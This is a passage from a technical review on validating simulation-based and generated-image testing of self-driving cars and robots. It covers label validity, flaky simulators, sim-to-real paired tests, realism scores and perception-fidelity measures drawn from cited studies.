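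Testers usually assume that an image's original label still applies after an edit. Riccio and Tonella (2022) checked this assumption in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* for five generators on three image-classification tasks: handwritten digits, house numbers in street photographs, and everyday objects.

Each generator started from images with a known label, such as the digit 5, and altered them until a classifier gave a different answer. For each generator, the researchers collected 100 images for each of the two digit-classification tasks and 20 for object classification. They then asked 220 people to identify what the images showed or mark them as showing nothing relevant. Two people judged each image, and the researchers dropped any image on which the two disagreed.

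People recognised an average of 81 percent of the generated images as house numbers, but only 38 percent of those still showed the original digit. For one generator, Sinvad, people accepted 90 percent of the images as house numbers, but only 9 percent of the accepted ones still matched their label. In one image, a 5 had turned into a clear 1. A classifier that correctly answers "1" is marked wrong because the image is still labelled 5.

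These generators are older than today's diffusion models, which often do much better. In *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote an image's caption and a diffusion model redrew the image to match, guided by the original outlines. People checked a random sample of 300 redrawn photographs and found only one that no longer matched its label. However, in a sample of 100 images that a classifier had got wrong, people judged only 82.7 percent valid.

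The second figure is the relevant one for a tester about to report failures, because broken images are more likely than good ones to cause errors and so collect among the failures. The two figures are also hard to reconcile. The classifier got 53 percent of all the redrawn images wrong. If 17 percent of those misclassified images were invalid, at least 9 percent of the whole set should be invalid, far more than one in 300. The assessors answered different types of question for the two samples, which may explain part of the difference.

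The same team redrew street scenes and found that vehicles were still present in all 24 images on which the assessors agreed, but pedestrians were still present in only 11 of 13. The sample is tiny, but the result is a concern for testing pedestrian detection. The perception model they tested did much worse on pedestrians in the redrawn scenes, and some of that drop may have come from marking it down for missing people who were no longer there.

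A generated image sometimes fails to match part of the prompt. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* describes prompts for a pedestrian in a red shirt that produced red shoes or trousers instead. This matters little if the label is just "pedestrian", but it matters more if the tester reports results by clothing colour or if the missing detail is a wheelchair. Crowded scenes seem to be harder. In *Text2Traffic* (2025), all the models that could generate a roadside camera view had some trouble matching the prompt.

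In a test of a whole car, the label is the rule that decides what counts as a pass, and that rule can be wrong even when the image is perfect. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a simulated car that runs a red light and passes because the test checks only that it stays in its lane. Editing an image can also make a correct rule wrong. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, edited a simulator's camera images while a car was driving, but left out snow because a slippery road might call for different steering.

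### Does a second run give the same verdict?

Engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the test or the software. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, generated 1,000 random tests for each of four set-ups and 100 for a slower fifth one, and ran every test ten times. They fixed the sources of randomness that the simulators let them control. The share of tests with mixed verdicts depended on the set-up and on the safety requirement:

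| Simulator and driving software | Tests with mixed verdicts |
|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (separate modules) | 0–6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one neural network) | 0–40% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot | 22–74% |
| BeamNG, lane-keeping on an empty road | 1% |

Running each test only once can miss many failures. With Pylot, single runs found 19 tests in which the car came too close to another vehicle, while ten runs of each test found 66. If a case fails in one run out of ten on average, a single run has a 90 percent chance of missing the failure, and ten runs have a 35 percent chance. It takes 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

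Some teams discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1 to 5 percent of tests were flaky and that the researchers left them out of their dataset. Amini and colleagues argue against this. They watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one that showed impossible events: the streets disappeared and the car was left off the ground. In many of the others, the car hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in the rest. Such mixed results can mean that the car is close to its limit, which is what a corner case is supposed to reveal.

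What to do about variation between repeated runs depends on its cause. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each, and 40 of them produced different counts of safety violations. In the worst one, the car drove through a street barrier every time because of a software bug, but the simulator reported from zero to five collisions. This is a fault in the simulator and should be fixed. In another scenario, tiny differences in position led to a safe crossing, two kinds of deadlock or a crash. A second simulator, MetaDrive, gave identical results in all 200 of its scenarios, though these were simpler and used different driving software.

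The system under test can also make results vary between runs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a lift controller that uses a randomised search to assign lifts, so it can behave differently each time even in a perfectly repeatable simulator. Fixing the random seed would make the test repeatable but hide part of the controller's real behaviour, so the tester should instead report the share of runs that fail.

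Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment. At five minutes per run, these preliminary runs take about 25 hours.

Reruns can't reveal errors that the simulator repeats every time, but running the case in a second simulator can expose some of them. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a method that prioritizes cases on which two simulators agree. Stocco's lecture slides, *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), compare the validity of failures found in different ways. The scores are 62 for a search in BeamNG alone and 46 for one in Donkey, a simpler simulator. They rise to 90 when separate searches in the two are combined, and to 99 when a single search uses both. The slides don't define the score, and they don't measure agreement with a real car or the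 number of real failures lost. Two simulators may share an error, and if only the more accurate one shows a real failure, a rule that requires agreement will discard it.

### Filters and human reviewers

Testers can't watch a million clips, so they use automatic filters. One common type uses a neural network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary images. The network rebuilds familiar images well but strange ones badly, so the filter rejects any image with a large rebuilding error.

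A filter that rejects images unlike the training data is likely to reject corner cases, which *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) defines as inputs from sparsely populated regions of that data. Riccio and Tonella tested two filters of this kind, which agreed with people 78 percent of the time overall. But one of the filters was right on only 11 percent of the images from a generator that added patches and lighting effects to handwritten digits. It rejected 65 images, all of which people could read, and accepted 28, of which people rejected 18. With photographs of objects, the filters accepted everything, including jumbles of realistic texture that people didn't recognise as any object.

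A filter that checks one specific property avoids part of this problem. In their simulator study, Baresi and colleagues compared the outline of the road before and after each edit and rejected the image if the two differed too much. People agreed on a judgement for 87 of 108 image pairs. Of these, the filter had accepted 51, including three in which the road had changed, and rejected 36, including 16 that were fine. The filter doesn't detect when a pedestrian disappears, and it depends on a second network to find the road, which may fail in the conditions the tester wants, such as a dust storm.

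The filter also can't determine whether an odd-looking image is a fair test. In that study, the editing method that people rated least realistic of the three exposed the most driving failures. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the images' odd appearance may have caused the failures, so the number of failures found is a poor way to choose a generator.

Human review works best if reviewers don't know the intended label or the verdict, because either could influence their judgement. In Riccio and Tonella's study, pairs of assessors agreed on only about three-quarters of the house-number images. Using a third reviewer or an "ambiguous" label would avoid discarding images that people find hard to read, which may be the corner cases a tester is looking for.

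### An illustrative triage

Suppose a world model generates 1,000 clips of a wheelchair user crossing behind a parked van, and the car passes 900 and fails 100. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Passes left | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 900 | 100 |
| Remove 120 clips with the wheelchair missing or far from its intended position | 785 | 95 |
| Remove 40 clips with motion beyond the friction limit | 755 | 85 |
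| Set aside 30 collisions that no car could avoid | 755 | 55 |
| Remove 10 failures in which reviewers find that the car acted correctly | 755 | 45 |
| Rerun all 45 failures and the 60 narrowest passes ten times each | 749 | 46, plus 5 unexplained |

Of the 120 clips with missing wheelchairs, 115 had been counted as passes. In the last step, 40 of the 45 failures recur, and six of the narrow passes fail at least once. The engineers start with these 46 repeatable failures and keep the five that did not recur on file, since a failure that occurs once in 11 runs may still be real.

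Reviewers also watch a random 100 of the 755 passes and find two in which the van hides the wheelchair for the whole clip. That suggests about 15 such clips among all the passes, so the tester adds an automatic check that the wheelchair comes into view. The tester uses a filter for unusual images only to choose which clips the reviewers watch first, not to delete any. The tester keeps the 30 unavoidable collisions on a separate list, because an estimate of the crash rate in operation would still have to include them.

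## Testing whether whole-system results carry over to reality

A simulated case can be possible, correctly labelled and repeatable, and the real car might still behave differently from the simulated one. The direct way to check is a paired test, in which the tester runs the same case in simulation and in reality and compares the results.

Comparing overall statistics is easier but can mislead. Suppose the car brakes hard once every 500 kilometres both in the simulator and on the road. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, points out that the simulated car may be braking because it wrongly detects pedestrians in crowds, and the real one because of shreds of tyre on a highway. The braking rates would then match even though the simulator had predicted none of the real events.

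### Running a paired test

The tester needs to track-test some cases that the simulated car failed, some that it passed narrowly and some that it passed comfortably. Testing only the failures, which engineers want to fix, would measure false alarms but miss false confidence, where the real car fails a case that the simulated car passed. False confidence is most likely among the narrow passes, where a small simulator error can change the verdict. The comfortable passes show whether the simulator also makes large errors. The tester should choose cases at random within each group, because results from hand-picked cases are weak evidence about the rest.

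The track run should use the same software version, starting positions and pass rule as the simulation. It still never matches the plan exactly. For example, the dummy may start half a second late, or the car may approach at 48 km/h instead of 50. The tester therefore logs the actual values and reruns the simulation with them. Otherwise, a difference between the track and simulation results may only reflect different test conditions.

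*Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (Fei, Andersson and Tingberg, 2024) describes how Volvo Cars matched simulated runs to track runs. The team drove three scenarios five times each on a test track: a stationary car ahead, a car cutting in, and a car ahead that changes lanes and reveals a stationary one. They aligned the recordings at a common distance from the target and set the simulated car's speed to the average of the track runs. They also adjusted the range of the simulated sensors until the simulated car detected the target at about the same distance as the real one.

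This last adjustment removes from the comparison a difference that a safety test may need to find, such as the real car detecting a wheelchair 15 metres later than the simulator predicted. The Volvo comparison therefore can't show whether the car will detect the target in time, but it can show whether the planning and control software behaves the same way after detection, which is what Volvo uses this simulator to evaluate.

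Each case needs several runs in both simulation and reality, because results can vary between runs in either setting. The tester then counts the results in a table with four cells: safe in both, unsafe in both, false alarm (unsafe only in simulation) and false confidence (unsafe only in reality).

The number of different cases limits what the table can establish. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of simulated passes fail in reality, a tester needs to test 59 randomly chosen passes in reality, rather than one case 59 times, and see no failures.

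### A hesitating pedestrian on the test track

The hesitating-pedestrian study by Fremont and colleagues was also an early paired test with a full-size car. They used a Lincoln MKZ and a pedestrian dummy to reproduce two simulated failures, three marginal passes and two comfortable passes on a track. A pass was marginal if slightly different timings led to a failure. About eight people spent half a day setting up the equipment and another half a day doing about 25 runs.

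| Verdict in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Marginal | 3 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Comfortably safe | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

For the simulated failures, 62.5 percent of track runs were unsafe, with an exact 95 percent confidence interval of about 24 to 92 percent. For the marginal and comfortable passes, 14 of 15 runs were safe, or 93 percent, with an interval of 68 to 99.8 percent. The share of unsafe runs among such passes could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to nearly a third.

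Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat all the runs as independent. Runs of the same case share its timings and any related simulator error, so 15 runs of five cases contain less information than single runs of 15 cases would. Four of the five cases that passed in simulation stayed safe in every track run, so the exact interval counted by case is 28 to 99.5 percent.

The table also doesn't show the level of agreement across all 1,294 simulated tests. Failures were rare in those tests, but about a third of the track runs were based on simulated failures, so any overall figure would need reweighting.

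Among the cases that passed in simulation, the only unsafe run was the first run of M3, a marginal case. The car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, measured between their centres, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. In two more runs of M3, the car stayed 6.36 and 5.73 metres away, close to the simulated value. M3 was marginal because of its timings. Its simulated distance was the second largest of the seven cases, and larger than in one of the comfortable passes, so a tester who judged risk by simulated distance alone would have ranked it among the safest.

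The test equipment may have contributed to the near miss. A person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so the timing varied between runs. In another marginal case, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. But when Fremont and colleagues replayed the car's data, they found a likely software fault in which Apollo's planner switched back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to pass first.

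The planner did the same in three of the five unsafe track runs of scenarios that had failed in simulation. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the fifth, the only collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. One of the two scenarios therefore produced two unsafe runs with different causes. Matching verdicts don't prove that the simulator reproduced the real fault, so a tester who wants to confirm that it did should compare the software's logs as well as the outcomes.

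The team also tried to separate simulator error from errors in carrying out the tests. They simulated four track runs five times each, using the timings measured on the track. They then measured the largest mismatch between pairs of paths, counting one metre or one second as one unit. The mismatch averaged 5 to 11 between the real path and its simulated copies but only 1 to 4 among the copies themselves, so much of the gap remained even with the measured timings. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope accurately. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough for simulation alone to support guarantees about the real car.

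### One simulator, opposite errors

Model cars make real tests much cheaper, because a crash does little damage. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) used a model car on indoor tracks to test two driving systems. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The other found obstacles with a lidar-type depth sensor and passed their positions to a separate planner.

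The team ran the systems in four settings. In pure simulation, both the car and its sensor data were virtual. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car moved around the room but its driving system received simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the real car moved and used its own sensors, and software added virtual objects to the sensor data. The fourth setting was an ordinary run in the real world.

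| Failures | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, same obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On the same course, pure simulation gave false alarms for the camera network and false confidence for the depth-sensor system. When the car moved to another room, simulation gave false confidence for the camera network instead. This simulator's accuracy therefore depends on the driving system and the test case, so a safety case cannot cite a single level of accuracy for it.

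Pooling the results would hide this. The three rows total five failures in 16 simulated runs and seven in 16 real ones, which looks like fair agreement, although simulation and reality disagree in every row. A study limited to easy cases would have shown perfect agreement, because neither system failed in any setting when the obstacles stood on straight sections in clear view.

To find out why the depth-sensor system failed in reality, Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed its perception and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, measured by cameras around the room. The real car then completed all eight runs, as did the simulated one, and the difference between their paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. Since the planner and the car could handle the course with correct positions, the failures must have come from perception. The ordinary simulated runs had not revealed the problem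 because their depth data was clean.

The same experiment shows that some large simulator errors don't affect a particular test result. In separate tests of the car's motion, the simulated car travelled 30 percent too far under the same throttle commands, and its left turns were much too tight. But when the planner had the true obstacle positions, simulation and reality agreed in all eight runs.

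Differences between the images also help explain why mixed reality agreed best with the real runs. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing corrected the car's motion, but the camera network still failed every time because it was trained on real images and still received simulated ones, which looked quite different. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, and the mixed images scored 0.93. In the unfamiliar room, the real surroundings probably made the network perform worse. The simulator did not reproduce that effect, but mixed reality kept the real surroundings in view.

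Each setting had only eight runs. If the depth-sensor system were equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality, a split as uneven as zero failures in eight runs versus four in eight would still occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. These are also too few runs to tell whether vehicle-in-the-loop testing, with two failures, was less accurate than mixed reality.

Another weakness of mixed reality is that a rare hazard is still synthetic. In the wheelchair test, the street would be real but the wheelchair would be a computer model. The team's software combines real and virtual depth data by keeping the nearer surface at each point, so a virtual wheelchair would give a clean signal even if a real wheelchair would not. Mixed reality also requires the physical car and a safe place to drive it, so it can't replace a million overnight simulations. It is better suited to rechecking the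 few hundred cases that matter most.

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) reports a larger comparison, using three camera networks and a 1:16-scale car. It covered 642 one-lap runs, half virtual and half physical. During each run, software altered the camera images, either with ordinary changes such as blur, fog and noise, or with adversarial patterns calculated to make the network steer the wrong way.

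Under the ordinary changes, the virtual cars completed 88 of 285 laps without leaving the road and the physical cars completed 79. These totals are close, but the physical failures were more serious. The physical cars left the track without recovering 191 times, compared with 152 times for the virtual cars. Results for particular changes differed more, and in both directions:

| Change to the camera images | Virtual laps completed | Physical laps completed |
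|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast or colour saturation | 18 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Blur | 21 of 75 | 13 of 75 |
| Reduced resolution or distortion | 30 of 45 | 35 of 45 |
| Adversarial patterns | 4 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

Stocco and colleagues suggest that the adversarial patterns were less effective on the physical car because real images are noisier and more varied than the simulator's. A tester who relied on the simulator would have worried too much about adversarial patterns and too little about changes in lighting.

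This was not a strict paired test, however, because the team trained each network twice, once on virtual images and once on real ones, and the virtual and physical cars ran different versions. Some of the disagreement may come from the training. In normal driving, the two versions of each network produced statistically indistinguishable steering commands, but the cars still took different paths along the lane, which checking the commands alone would not have revealed. Delays in the physical car's steering may partly explain the different paths.

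Stocco and colleagues also propose a way to choose which runs that passed in simulation to repeat on the track. They measure how uncertain the network was during each run, repeat the half with the highest uncertainty and skip the rest. Testers who use this method should still repeat a random sample of the skipped runs, because a network can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low.

### Similar paths and speeds

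Developers often compare the simulated car's driving with the real car's instead of comparing their pass-or-fail results. This uses more of the data from each run and works even when nothing goes wrong. But a small difference in path can determine whether the car hits someone, while a large one may be harmless.

In the Volvo study, most correlations between simulated and real signals were above 0.9, but correlation measures whether two curves rise and fall together, not whether their values are close. If the real car stops one metre from a wheelchair and the simulated car stops eight metres away, their speed curves can still have a correlation close to 1.

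For this reason Fei and colleagues also calculated relative errors. The error in speed was below 10 percent in every run. In the hardest scenario, where the car ahead moved aside and revealed a stationary one, the error reached 44 percent for distance to the target in one run and 37 percent for acceleration. They attribute the larger errors to two track runs that went less well than the others. Still, this scenario is the most like a corner case, because the target appears late and the car has to brake hard.

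In *Empirical Simulation Validation*, Hungar, Temme and colleagues (2023) compared proving-ground tests with simulations in seven scenarios. The work was part of VVM, a German project on methods for validating automated vehicles. They used a research car with Level 4 automation, meaning it can drive itself without human supervision under defined conditions. They ran the same driving software in both settings and replayed the other car's recorded movements in the simulator.

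Hungar and colleagues present detailed results for a left turn across the path of an oncoming car. The real and simulated cars both turned ahead of the oncoming car and followed nearly the same path. Their speeds stayed within 1 metre per second of each other, a tolerance the researchers describe as illustrative. A car that is 1 metre per second slower throughout a five-second turn ends up five metres behind. That is harmless if the gap in traffic is large, as it was here, but it could cause a collision if the gap is only just big enough. A stronger test would repeat the turn with progressively smaller gaps and check whether both cars start waiting for the oncoming car at the same gap size.

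The sensor detections differed even though the decisions matched. The simulated lidar produced too few "ghost objects" (detections of things that aren't there). A ghost object on an empty road could make the real car brake sharply with traffic behind it. Even if a simulator reproduces a left turn well, it will rarely show this hazard if it rarely produces ghost objects.

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, reports a single figure for its simulator: 99.7 percent realism. Waabi rebuilds real drives in the simulator, runs the same version of its driving software and compares the two paths. Urtasun gives the formula as

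$$\text{realism score} = (1 - \text{average relative distance}) \times 100$$

This is a paired comparison of the whole system, so it is more informative than an image-quality score. But Urtasun does not say what the distance is relative to. A truck travelling at 100 km/h for 20 seconds covers about 556 metres, so if the distance is relative to the length of the drive, 0.3 percent is 1.7 metres, almost half the width of a lane.

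An average can also hide poor scores in the runs that matter most. If 99 runs out of 100 score 99.9 and one scores 80, the average is still 99.7. Urtasun describes the tests as extensive but does not say how many there were, how widely the scores varied or how many cases were rare or dangerous. The five examples in the announcement show lane changes, an exit ramp and merging traffic, with scores between 99.0 and 99.8. None shows a collision, an emergency stop or a pedestrian. Waabi has published support only for routine highway manoeuvres, although Urtasun calls the result "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator reproduces real driving.

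The method also makes rare cases hard to include, because Waabi can rebuild only what its trucks have recorded. Anyone assessing a figure like this should ask for the number of different cases, the worst scores, and a separate table of verdicts for cases where the truck had to brake or swerve to avoid a collision.

### Robots in a generated world

Robot developers have begun to run paired tests with world models. At Google DeepMind, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025) tested policies (the trained models that control a robot) for a two-armed tabletop robot. They trained the video model Veo 2 further on robot data. The adapted model starts from images taken by the robot's four cameras and generates what those cameras would record as the policy moves the robot.

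The main comparison covered eight versions of the policy, five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot succeeded. The team ran more than 1,600 real trials, including the later tests with unusual scenes.

The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones. The predicted rates themselves were too low. To measure errors in ranking, the team used a score called mean maximum rank violation:

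$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j|\, w_{ij}$$

where $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For an invented example, take three policies that really succeed 60, 70 and 80 percent of the time, and a simulator that predicts 20, 40 and 30 percent. It has swapped the second and third policies, whose real rates differ by 10 points. The score is therefore (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.07, which is close to a perfect 0, even though every prediction is at least 30 points too low.

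A simulator that ranks policies correctly but gets their failure rates wrong helps a developer choose the better of two policies, but it doesn't show whether either is good enough. A claim about how often a system fails needs an accurate rate, so the simulated rate must be corrected using paired data from simulated and real tests.

The team then tested less familiar scenes. They used an image model to edit photographs of the table, adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle, and recreated these scenes as closely as they could with real objects. For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the new objects most. The ranking score was 0.06. All five policies compared on new objects did badly, which made it harder to tell whether the simulator had ranked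 them correctly.

The generated videos also showed how the policy failed. In one, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a more familiar banana.

For the safety tests, a language model kept only scenes in which the danger depended on both the instruction and the image. In one simulated scene, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a person's hand next to the block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying inside, which could have broken the screen. The researchers then set up the same scenes with props, so that no real hand was at risk, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. This is good support for claims that the system has a fault.

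Choromanski and colleagues don't measure how often the simulator gives false confidence. They show examples of simulated failures that recurred in reality, but they don't report the number of attempts or any real-world results for dangerous scenes that the robot handled safely in simulation. Although the simulator predicts low success rates, it may still underestimate danger. A simulated robot that drops the scissors too often will fail at more tasks, but it may also fail to complete a harmful action that the real robot would carry out.

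The model still had trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones. In one video, a new object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. The eight-second limit also excludes hazards that take longer to develop, such as a cup that the robot puts near the edge of a table and knocks off a minute later.

### What published studies measure

Few studies in the wider literature on automated driving compare safety verdicts from simulation with those from reality. In their October 2026 mapping, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 222 of 235 studies (94 percent) report some form of validation or measurement, and that 132 compare simulation with reality directly or through matched cases. The studies mostly measure sensor data or perception (107 studies) and driving behaviour, such as speed and path (96). Only 34 measure safety outcomes, such as collisions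 or the time remaining before one, and eight report pass or fail results or how often the automated system disengaged.

Few studies cover enough steps to connect a simulator error with its consequences. Only three measure sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together. Even these may not show that a particular error in the sensor data changed the car's behaviour and, through it, the safety verdict.

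The mapping calls for shared sets of paired simulated and real runs that report all four combinations of pass and fail verdicts and separate routine cases from those near the pass threshold. Outsiders can seldom build such a set from existing work because 80 percent of the studies report no public code, data or other test material.

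## Testing whether perception results on synthetic images carry over to real ones

In the model-car experiment, the depth-sensor failures that simulation missed came from perception. Testers can study perception without a track by running the same perception model on a real photograph and on a synthetic image of the same scene. The method requires a real photograph, so it takes the least work for scenes that somebody has already recorded.

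Results on synthetic and real images can agree in several ways. If a detector misses the wheelchair in 10 of 100 photographs and in 10 of their 100 synthetic twins, its absolute accuracy carries over exactly. If a second detector misses 20 in each set, the ranking of the two models carries over as well. But if the first detector fails on both versions of only one scene, the synthetic images have revealed just one of its ten real failures, the number expected by chance. As with the robot policies, a correct ranking is enough to choose between two models, but finding faults requires the synthetic failures to occur in the same scenes as the real ones.

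### Why a convincing image can still mislead a model

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that people recognise a wheelchair mainly by its shape, whereas image classifiers rely heavily on texture. They collected 30,000 renditions of 200 kinds of object, including paintings, toys and embroideries. ResNet-50, a standard network, misclassified 7.9 percent of ordinary photographs of these objects and 63.9 percent of the renditions, although human reviewers had confirmed what each rendition showed. A modern renderer comes much closer to a photograph than embroidery does, but it may still get textures wrong, for example by drawing asphalt too smooth or leaving out the grain of a camera sensor.

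Errors too small to see can matter because a network adds up contributions from many pixels. For example, a model's score might be a weighted sum of 100,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, with weights of about 0.001. Changing every pixel by 0.004, roughly one brightness step out of 255, can then shift the score by 0.4 if all the changes push it in the same direction. Random noise mostly cancels out in such a sum, but a renderer tends to repeat the same error across the whole image, so the effects can add up. Real networks are more complicated, but they can be just as sensitive.

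Image-quality scores don't measure this sensitivity. FID compares whole sets of images. *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026) also uses LPIPS, which compares the features of two images patch by patch to approximate how similar they look to people. Both scores use features from a general-purpose network, not from the system under test.

Such scores can hide errors in small objects as well as rare ones. A wheelchair measuring 25 by 50 pixels fills about 0.3 percent of a 1248 by 376 pixel image. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fidelity*, cite earlier work in which FID and LPIPS correlated poorly with how well models performed their tasks.

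### Four levels of comparison

Safaei and colleagues extend an earlier scheme that compares a real image with its synthetic twin at several points in the perception model. They add a level that compares the evidence behind the model's output.

| Level | What the tester compares | What a close match can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Colour and brightness of the two images | Tiny differences to which the model is very sensitive |
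| Internal features | Activity in the model's inner layers | Differences in the few features that decide the output |
| Outputs | Boxes, outlines or steering angles | The same answer reached for different reasons |
| Evidence | Image regions that decide the output | Errors in the method used to find those regions |

For outputs, the test looks like this. Let $F$ be the perception model, $x_s$ a synthetic image and $x_r$ a real image that fits the same description of the scene. The synthetic image passes if

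$$\text{there is some } x_r \text{ with } D(F(x_s), F(x_r)) \le \varepsilon$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two outputs and the tester chooses the tolerance $\varepsilon$. One matching photograph is enough, so a vague description makes the test easy to pass. If the description is only "wheelchair on a crossing", a synthetic image in which the detector misses the wheelchair could match a blurred photograph taken at dusk. An exact twin, with the same camera position and objects, gives a much stricter test.

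The earlier scheme also includes a version of the output test that counts only outputs with a real effect on the vehicle's safety. This suits the wheelchair case, because missing a wheelchair should count for more than slightly misplacing a kerb.

Safaei and colleagues describe a steering model that turns 20 degrees left in both the real and synthetic versions of a scene. It reacts to a pedestrian in the photograph but to a road sign in the synthetic image, so if the tester removes the sign from the synthetic scene, the model may drive straight on. Matching outputs are enough for a tester who only wants to know about scenes already photographed. Synthetic corner cases are useful because they go beyond those scenes, and their results are more likely to carry over to real images if the model uses the same parts of the image in both versions.

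### Comparing the evidence behind an output

Decisive-feature fidelity is one way to measure whether perception results on synthetic images carry over to real ones. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far.

The method starts by finding a small change to the image that would change the model's output. Let $x$ be the image and $s(x)$ a single number that summarises the output, such as the steering value. An algorithm sets a target 0.1 away from the current value and adjusts a copy of the image, $x'$, to minimise

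$$(s(x') - s_{\text{target}})^2 + w \cdot \text{mean}|x' - x| + \lambda \cdot \text{TV}(x')$$

The first term moves the output towards the target, the second keeps the change small, and the third penalises speckle by adding up differences between neighbouring pixels. The weights $w$ and $\lambda$ balance the three terms. After 60 or 80 steps, the algorithm picks the smallest change that moved the output at least 80 percent of the way to the target.

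The decisive map is the size of that change at each pixel, averaged over the three colour channels. If fading a lane line slightly is enough to alter the steering, the map has high values along the line. The researchers average each map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells and compute

$$\text{DFF} = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256}\left(M_r(p) - M_s(p)\right)^2$$

where $M_r(p)$ and $M_s(p)$ are the values in cell $p$ for the real and synthetic images. Despite the name, a lower value means higher fidelity. For an invented example, suppose the real map has a value of 0.04 in four cells along a lane line, and the synthetic map has 0.04 in four cells of sky instead. Eight cells then differ by 0.04, which gives a distance of 0.00005.

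The real images came from KITTI, a set of recordings made by a car driving around Karlsruhe. Virtual KITTI 2 rebuilds five of those drives in a game engine, with the camera following the same path. Safaei and colleagues trained ten diffusion models to turn Virtual KITTI's maps of object outlines into street images. One learned only to reproduce the Virtual KITTI picture. Three others were also rewarded for matching outputs, and the remaining six were rewarded for matching evidence. The team used 96 scenes from three drives and tested three frozen (not retrained) models. One predicted a steering angle, one marked the drivable area and one marked lane lines.

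Output agreement was only weakly correlated with the distance between maps. The rank correlations were +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. They would have been strongly negative if matching outputs implied matching evidence. For steering, the evidence differed slightly more when the outputs were closer. On 60 scenes from two other drives, all three correlations were close to zero.

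Appearance and internal features did not predict the map distance much better. Its correlation with LPIPS was no stronger than 0.22 in either direction, and its correlation with a measure of the models' own internal features was no stronger than 0.20. The one exception was the drivable-area model on the two other drives, where a standard measure of structural similarity had a correlation of −0.41 with the distance, so images closer to their target tended to preserve the evidence.

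The study has weaknesses as a test of good simulators. Its appearance scores compare each generated image with the Virtual KITTI picture, while its output scores use the real photograph for comparison, so the appearance results show little about photographic realism. The outputs also agreed poorly. For the generator trained only to reproduce the picture, the drivable areas in the real and generated images had an average overlap of 0.38, where 1 is perfect. Three of the ten generators produced visibly broken scenes, although leaving them out did not make output agreement a better guide. Images that preserve the outputs well might also preserve the evidence more consistently.

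A correlation near zero could also mean that the measure is mostly noise. To check this, Safaei and colleagues made two copies of the steering model and trained both on images with a small patch in the top left corner. The patch's brightness indicated the correct steering angle in one copy's training images but was unrelated to it in the other's. They then set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original model. The map for the copy that relied on the patch was 3.5 times as concentrated there as expected by chance. Its distance from the original model's map was 0.00049, compared with 0.00023 for the copy that used the road.

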